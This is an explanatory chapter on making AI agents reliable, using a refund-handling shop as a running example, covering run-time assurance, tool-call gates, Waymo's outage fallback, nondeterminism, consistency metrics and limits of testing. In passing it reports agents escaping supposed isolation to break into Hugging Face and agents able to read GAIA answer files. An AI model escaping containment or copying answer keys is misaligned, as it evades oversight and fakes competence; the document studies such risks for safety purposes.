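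Handing low-confidence cases to staff is worthwhile only if the confidence score identifies the likely errors. The refund agent failed on 20 of its 400 saved requests. Suppose the shop hands the 100 least confident cases to staff, and these include 12 of the failures. The agent then makes 8 errors in the remaining 300 cases, so its risk falls from 5% to 2.7% at 75% coverage. If the score is uninformative, the 100 cases include about five failures, so the risk stays at about 5% even though staff now handle a quarter of the requests.

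Abstention also needs someone or something to take over. At 500 conversations a day, this threshold would send about 125 to staff.

### Run-time assurance

A person can review a refund before it is issued, but an aircraft heading for the ground needs a fallback that acts immediately. Control engineers have a design for this called the Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance in which a small trusted mechanism overrides an untrusted controller when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works.

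1. The primary controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to verify it.
2. A monitor uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to predict the state that the command would produce.
3. If that state is in a "safe set", a switch passes the command on. Otherwise it sends the command of a verified backup controller.
4. The primary controller gets control back when the danger has passed. Some designs return it at once, and others wait for a fixed time or a human decision.

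The safe set excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. A car with maximum deceleration *a*, speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall is in the safe set only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

The boundary has to allow for the time it takes to switch. A car moving at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor and switch take half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts braking. The monitor must therefore intervene at least 35 metres before the point where the car has to stop.

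A system that starts in the safe set is guaranteed to stay there, whatever the primary controller does. The switch accepts only commands that lead to another safe state. Engineers choose the safe set so that the backup controller can always keep the system inside it, so a safe command is always available. Developers can replace the neural network without repeating the safety proof, although the new network may do its ordinary job worse.

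This works only if the model of the vehicle is accurate or has known error bounds, and the sensors report the true state. The backup controller must stay within what the brakes or control surfaces can physically do, and the monitor and switch must work in time. The constraints must also cover every relevant hazard, because a monitor that checks only for the wall will not protect a cyclist.

The assumption about sensors is especially problematic when the monitor gets its information about the world from a learned system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex approach to perception, where a learned component and a safety component cooperate.

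Verifying the backup controller can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the backup controller keeps proposing complete escape plans, and the system stores the latest one that passed a safety check. If the next proposal fails, the vehicle follows the stored plan. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

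F-16s carry a run-time assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in which the human pilot is the primary controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one said a single false recovery would probably make them do so. The designers therefore wanted it to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

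The design is still current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts Simplex as its run-time layer for learned controllers.

### Limits on what agents can do

Nobody can calculate a safe set of states for an agent that handles refunds, the way engineers can for a braking car, because no equations of motion describe a conversation. But the agent affects the world only through its tools, and ordinary software can check each tool call before it runs.

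The shop's table already includes restricted permissions, spending caps and rules that depend on current records, such as the order's age. An output schema adds another limit by requiring each call to have a set form, for example an order number, an amount and a reason from a list.

These limits need to be enforced as well as stated in the agent's instructions. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

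*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how much checks help on the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Its tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's written policy forbids. In 78% of the failures observed with GPT-4o mini, a small model, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

Four added checks, called gates, each compare a proposed change with the database and a policy rule, then allow the change or reject it with a reason. With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 runs. The chance of succeeding at a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that test was not repeated.

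Almost all the benefit came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. A gate for baggage rules blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate.

An agent can still fail a task after a gate correctly blocks one of its actions. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same gate and failed all five runs. GPT-5.2 did worse with the gates than without them on three tasks where they intervened. On a set of retail tasks, where the tools already enforced the rules, successes fell from 40 out of 64 to 37. The drop could be due to chance, but a bug in the new checks had blocked some corrected requests.

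The improvement in success may not carry over to other settings. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to write them, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from similar gates on τ²-bench. The case for gates is stronger when the aim is to stop one specified violation, because a correct gate stops it every time it runs. If a gate crashed, Reddy and colleagues' software let the call through. For refunds, the shop should probably block the call and send the case to staff.

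A badly worded rule can make an agent useless. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into checks on an agent's actions. In the software's raw output, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past that point.

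Enforcing some rules also requires a memory of earlier actions. For example, a rule may say that a coding agent must run the tests before it saves a change to the shared code. *ActPlane* (2026) tested 38 rules for coding agents, 18 of which involved more than one event. Its system, which enforces rules at the operating-system level and remembers earlier events, detected 77.2% of violations. Three other methods, which checked tool calls, detected 34% to 40%.

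*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that tracks which messages, documents and tool results may have influenced each proposed action. FORGE can block an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a confidential file influenced it, while allowing an email based only on public information. Its guarantee depends on a complete record of these influences and a policy that expresses what the user wants.

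The checks add little delay. In *AgentSpec* (2025), evaluating the rules took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while whole agent runs took about 10 to 25 seconds. Asking a person for approval adds however long that person takes to reply.

For the refund agent, the refund tool should enforce the table's limits on the order, the amount and the card before it pays. It should also add up earlier refunds, because two $150 refunds on one order would each pass a $200 limit on single payments but together exceed the limit for the order. Once the day's total reaches $2,000, further requests go to staff, including those from honest customers.

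A refund can pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose a customer asks for $120 for a broken lamp, and the dates, amount, card and daily total are all in order. The attached photograph may show somebody else's lamp, or the shop may have sent a replacement last week and recorded it in a system the tool does not read. The limits cap the loss at $120, but they do not show that the customer was owed the money. They also do not help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, because a refusal involves no refund call to check.

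### When a whole fleet needs its fallback at once

A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail when hundreds use it together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis there, told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

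Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. When a car is uncertain, it may ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours of a power outage. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and the remote workers fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

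Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and one car could stop several times. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times.

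*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped taking passengers, so suspending a service evidently does not clear its cars off the road.

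Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, because the cars were built to handle dark traffic lights, but their fallback relied on a limited number of remote workers, and the power cut made many cars need them at once. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the operator handles each car separately.

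The refund shop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If its order database fails, the agent should hand every conversation to staff, who would then get 500 a day instead of the 125 they had planned for. The shop therefore needs a second fallback, such as a message promising a reply within two days.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark areas without power. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a company director as saying that cars in these areas no longer need to ask for confirmation. This reduces the remote workers' load, but also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution.

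Construction zones and flooding have also caused trouble since. In November 2026, KTVU reported that Waymo had been ordered to stop driving on California freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (*Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). That same week, several cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and Waymo then paused its service there (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo acted earlier for the next storms, stopping all service in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the bad weather arrived (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

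## Measuring how consistently an unchanged system behaves

The refund shop's agent handled 380 of its 400 saved requests acceptably. If the shop runs the same requests again the next day without changing anything, it may count 376 or 383 acceptable responses, and some of the failures may be on different requests. Until the shop knows how large this ordinary variation is, it can't tell whether a later drop means something has gone wrong.

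### Why the same request gets different answers

Some of the variation comes from drawing words at random, which stops at temperature zero. Even then, repeating a request often produces different text, although in theory it shouldn't.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains this nondeterminism in detail. It starts with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the company added the same eight numbers in random orders, it got 102 different totals.

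Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model gives different outputs for the same input, the cause is not the order in which a graphics chip (GPU) finishes the many additions it does at once, although this is a common explanation. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

The order of the additions changes with the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, each GPU core can do a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits long sums among several cores and then combines the partial totals. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see or control, so the differences look random to them.

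To see how much this matters, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Of the 1,000 responses, 992 then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences appeared later in the text.

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, ordinary software may split a sum over 1,000 stored positions into four blocks of 250 one time and a different number of blocks the next. The modified software fixes the block size at 256, which always gives three full blocks and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

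Deterministic software runs more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The company had not tried hard to make it faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, added the same idea to their software.

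Deterministic output makes it much easier to reproduce a failure and find its cause, but it solves only part of the refund shop's problem. The shop rents its model, so only the provider can switch deterministic output on. Even then, a different GPU or software version may give different results. The input must also be identical, and customers rarely word a complaint in exactly the same way. If the model is almost evenly split between paying and refusing, a trivial rewording may still reverse its answer.

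### Counting repeated runs

The shop therefore has to measure how much the outcomes vary, by running each request several times. Two common measures are pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds on a request 90% of the time and the runs are independent, then for five runs:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

pass^5 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

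The first measure suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as programmers can with automated tests. The second suits the refund agent, because each customer gets only one attempt and every attempt counts. Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting all-of-*k* results for AI systems.

Testers usually do more than *k* runs and average over every possible set of *k* runs. With *c* successes in *n* runs, pass^*k* is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass@*k* is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in five runs out of six has a pass@4 of 100% but a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%.

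Rabanser and colleagues add a measure of outcome consistency, which does not depend on whether the repeated result is a success or a failure. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's score is

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. At a 90% success rate, the score is 0.8² = 0.64.

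Suppose two agents each attempt 100 requests several times and succeed in 90% of all runs. The first has a 90% chance of success on every request, so its outcome consistency is 0.64 and its pass^5 is 59%. The second always handles the same 90 requests correctly and always fails on the other 10, so its outcome consistency is 1 and its pass^5 is 90%. The second agent is easier to manage if the shop can recognise the requests it fails on beforehand and exclude them, as with the self-driving system that fails in fog.

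Real agents fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always passing some tasks while always failing the rest. In Reddy and colleagues' airline tests, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 29.6% of runs without the added checks. It passed 8% of tasks five times out of five, compared with the 0.2% expected if every task had been equally hard for it and the 29.6% expected if it had always passed or always failed each task.

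Five runs make an agent look more consistent than it is, because some tasks get five identical results by luck. With *K* runs, the expected score is too high by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, where *p* is now the true success rate. With five runs, the first agent would therefore score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent whose results were coin tosses would score 0.2 instead of 0.

Results from the preprint of Rabanser and colleagues' paper are not comparable with later results. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the original formula overestimated variation, so any task without five identical results scored 0. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes out of five scores 0.36.

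### Confidence, robustness and safety

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the study. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does a task keep succeeding or keep failing? |
| | Action types | Do runs use the same mix of actions? |
| | Action order | Do runs take those actions in the same order? |
| | Resources | How much do cost, time and number of calls vary? |
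| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Does stated confidence match the success rate? |
| | Discrimination | Is confidence higher for successes than for failures? |
| | Brier score | How far is each stated confidence from the actual result? |
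| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | How mild are the violations that occur? |

For the three predictability measures, the researchers asked each agent after every task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, which they converted to a number *c* between 0 and 1. The result *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. To measure calibration, they sorted the *N* tasks into groups with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate:

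calibration = 1 − Σ (tasks in group / *N*) × |success rate − average confidence|

Discrimination (also known as AUROC) takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines both properties:

Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

(Most authors leave out the "1 −", so that lower is better.)

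Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on all 100 requests and succeeds on 90. Its calibration is a perfect 1 and its Brier score is 0.91, but staff can't use its confidence to find the ten failures. A second agent states 60% on its 90 successes and 40% on its 10 failures. Its calibration is only 0.6 and its Brier score is 0.84, yet the shop could catch all ten failures by sending every case below 50% to staff. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score for their overall predictability figure, so the less useful agent would rank first. An operator who plans to hand uncertain cases to people should look at discrimination separately.

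The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.25, scores 0.995. That agent would still break a rule in ten of the refund shop's 500 conversations a day. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but serious harm.

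### What the tests of 15 models found

The study used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files or calculations. τ-bench is the simulated customer-service desk, where a run succeeds only if the final state of the database is right. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Such errors distort measures of confidence as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

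They ran each task five times and also tested five rewordings of it, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce. To test the environment measure, they changed formats, such as "14:00" to "2:00 PM", and renamed the tools' parameters. They also made tool calls fail at random.

Over two years of new models, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents usually chose similar actions in each run but in a different order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Their costs also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA.

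Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low for all models, with scores on the dashboard from 0.55 to 0.87. The four most accurate agents have the four highest scores, partly because an agent that rarely fails has little room to vary. The least accurate agent, with 16.7% accuracy, scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. The most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.85, which means that over five runs it both passed and failed on roughly one task in five. It seems fair to call that consistency low for a service that handles refunds without supervision.

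Rewording the requests reduced the agents' accuracy by 4% to 24% of its normal level. Most of the leading models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's customer-service tasks allow only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading has little effect, whereas in GAIA's open-web tasks it can change the direction of the whole search.

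Most models scored close to 1 for faults and changed formats, but the fault scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The test software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, then retried up to three times, with a higher chance of recovery each time. According to the published pseudocode, only about 2% of calls would have ended in an error the agent had to handle.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models and was best in Anthropic's Claude models, but nearly all agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident cases worked no better for most models than setting aside cases at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is discouraging for the refund shop, whose plan to hand low-confidence cases to staff depends on good discrimination.

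The study's results on consistency have two limitations. The researchers could not set the temperature for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Some of these models' variation may therefore come from ordinary random sampling, which makes comparisons with the other models uneven. The researchers also used only one harness for each set of tasks, and a different harness might give different results.

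While checking the GAIA software, the team found that agents could get the answers from a file stored next to the task or from websites that host copies of the test. An agent that did this would look accurate and consistent without having solved anything. The team blocked access to both sources before producing the final results.

In late November 2026 the dashboard still covered only the paper's 15 models, the newest of which came out in May.

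### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Each model answered every task six times without tools.

The strictest measure requires a model to answer each of the four tasks in a family correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this measure.

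| Model | Single try (pass@1) | At least one of four (pass@4) | Four out of four (pass^4) | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

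Part of the drop in the last column comes from requiring so many correct answers at once. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would complete only 70% of the families. It completed 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in a few tasks. Its pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 percentage points, so it gets nearly every task either right every time or wrong every time, and most of its remaining failures are on tasks it always gets wrong. The same difference is 31 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

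Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability, since all of them solved at least one task in almost every family. This test is generous, because one correct answer among 16, on any of four tasks, is enough. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from tasks that a model got wrong in all six runs, where unreliability is hard to distinguish from inability.

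The variants do show that one example is a poor test of a whole kind of task. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four variants. Models from different companies often failed on the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. The refund shop should test several versions of each kind of request.

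When the researchers reduced how much GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned before answering, its score on the strictest measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A baseline is therefore valid only for the reasoning setting the shop used when recording it.

More reasoning helped much less on visual tasks. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, typically a position or count. An agent that judges photographs of damaged goods relies on this weaker ability to read images.

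These figures are not everyday success rates, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during the test's development. The strictest measure has no human score for comparison, because people answered only the original tasks, once each and without calculators. They were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try.

### Is consistency worth measuring separately?

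Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the two with 90% success above, so reliability needs separate measures. Rabanser and colleagues accept that these measures would become redundant if agents were perfect, because an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but they say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The possible size of such differences depends on the agent's accuracy. If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs, its pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%. At 99%, it must be between 95% and 99%. Repeated runs therefore add little once a system is almost always right, but the shop has to establish that it is, using requests worded the way its customers word them. Even at 99%, an agent that handles 500 conversations a day fails in about five of them, and the shop needs a way to find those failures.

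Another objection is that variation is sometimes desirable, as with the marketing speech. An agent that tries different routes may also get around an obstacle. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares AI models with human survey respondents, counts too much consistency as an error. On one set of questions, people gave matching answers to different wordings about 85% of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90% of the time and eight others 100%, so all nine varied less than people do.

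Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of their measures can leave out or reinterpret any that conflict with their purpose. That choice is clearer when made for specific behaviours. The refund agent may phrase its replies differently each time, and it usually doesn't matter whether it looks up the order before or after asking for a photograph. But it must check who the customer is before revealing anything about the order, and it should give two customers with the same claim the same decision. The shop should measure consistency on those two points and ignore differences in wording.

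## What tests before deployment can establish

A test result describes only the cases in the test. The refund shop wants to know how often its agent will fail on future customer requests. It can learn this from a test only if it knows how the test cases relate to those requests.

### From test cases to expected use

Wiesbrock proposes drawing test cases at random in proportion to expected use, which makes clear how test results relate to performance in deployment. But such a sample contains few rare cases, and mistakes may do the most harm in those cases.

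Suppose one request in ten is for more than $100. A random sample of 400 then contains about 40 of these. If the agent fails on 14% of them, the 95% interval for that failure rate runs from about 3% to 25%, which is too wide to be much use.

The shop can instead test 200 large requests and 200 small ones. Say the agent fails on 28 of the large ones (14%) and 8 of the small ones (4%). The raw failure rate is 9%, but this is misleading because half the test cases were large. Weighting each group by its expected share gives

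0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%

The interval for large requests narrows to between 9% and 19%, but the overall rate becomes slightly less certain, at plus or minus 2.5 percentage points instead of 2.1. If large requests double to 20% of the total before Christmas, the shop can reweight the same results and expect an overall failure rate of 6%.

A single overall error rate is still a poor target when some failures are much worse than others. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a stricter approach, in which engineers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, require lower error rates where the harm would be worse, and check each scenario separately. The testers collect their data independently of the developers.

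### When a test finds no failures

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures.

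*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. The system chooses from preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne or oral medicines. In the first stage, with 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second, with 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians review only a weekly sample.

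If the system made no errors on 100 independent patients, the upper limit on its error rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. With no errors on 500 patients, it would be 0.60%. A single error would raise these limits to about 4.7% and 0.9%. These figures illustrate the formula and are not results from the pilot.

Test results also depend on what counts as an error. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If clinicians disagreed with 4% of recommendations and each disagreement counted as an error, the chance of no errors in 100 patients would be 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2%. An error-free record is therefore likely only if "error" means something more serious than a clinician's disagreement.

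Test results also depend on who judges them. In a separate Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. Those physicians were Doctronic's own, and the state has since begun an independent review. If reviewers notice only 80% of errors, finding none in 500 patients limits the true error rate to about 0.75%, rather than the 0.6% that would apply if they noticed every error.

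### What weakens the limit

The formula treats each case as separate evidence, but test cases often resemble one another. Suppose the shop writes 50 requests and rewords each one ten times to make 500. If the agent always handles all ten versions of a request the same way, the shop has effectively tested only 50 cases, and passing every test puts an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

The versions usually agree only partly. If a test has *n* cases in groups of *m*, and results in the same group have a correlation of *r*, it gives roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent cases. When *m* is 10 and *r* is 0.3, the 500 requests are equivalent to about 135 independent ones, and the limit is 2.2%. Running one request several times adds even less information, because those runs often all succeed or all fail.

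A change in who uses the system can make the limit wrong. Suppose an acne system makes errors on 5% of patients over 50 and on nobody else. If only ten of its first 500 patients are over 50, it has a 60% chance of making no errors on those 500. If half of its later patients are over 50, its error rate will be 2.5%, four times the limit that the error-free results seemed to establish.

The National Academies point to a similar problem with monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can measure a monitor's error rate on held-back examples, but the measurement is valid only if the unfamiliar inputs that arise in deployment resemble those examples, which nobody can check beforehand.

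An update also weakens the limit, since all the evidence comes from the old version. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company and the state amend the pilot's safety protocol if all parties sign. If an amendment brought in a new model, the count of clean cases for that model would start from zero. The old record would still be relevant if the two models behaved alike, but that would need separate evidence.

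After fixing the failures that a test finds, the shop needs a fresh sample of requests for the next test. If it corrects its instructions until all 400 saved requests succeed, the formula gives a limit of 0.75%, but that limit is invalid because the shop chose the instructions to suit those requests.

### Failures too rare for testing

To show that the refund agent reveals another customer's address in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 conversations with no such disclosure, which is two months of traffic. Aircraft and cars have to meet far stricter requirements.

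For software whose failure could bring down an airliner, the usual target is less than one failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate this. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming that would take just as much testing.

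*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a program that has run for a time *t* without failing. With no other evidence, the chance that it runs for a further time *s* without failing is about *t*/(*t* + *s*). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only about an even chance of doing so for a second year.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and their software would almost certainly change in that time.

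These results limit what testing alone can establish. The shop can know that its refund tool rejects payments above $200 without testing a sample, because ordinary code enforces the limit and a programmer can check that code. A limit like this is usually better evidence against very rare and very harmful failures than a test that found none.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Language models allow a measurement that is not available for car crashes. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a small probability of complying, which testers can often calculate or estimate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet occurred:

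1. For each test prompt, measure the probability *p* that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score that, say, only one prompt in a million would exceed.

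The straight line is an approximation from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. One prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above about 1.7%.

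Jones and colleagues tested this method mainly on prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

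The total risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. For example, if a million prompts each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to the model, and they extrapolated at most about a thousandfold. Real services may handle millions of times more prompts than their tests contain.

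Forecasts can fail over much shorter extrapolations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

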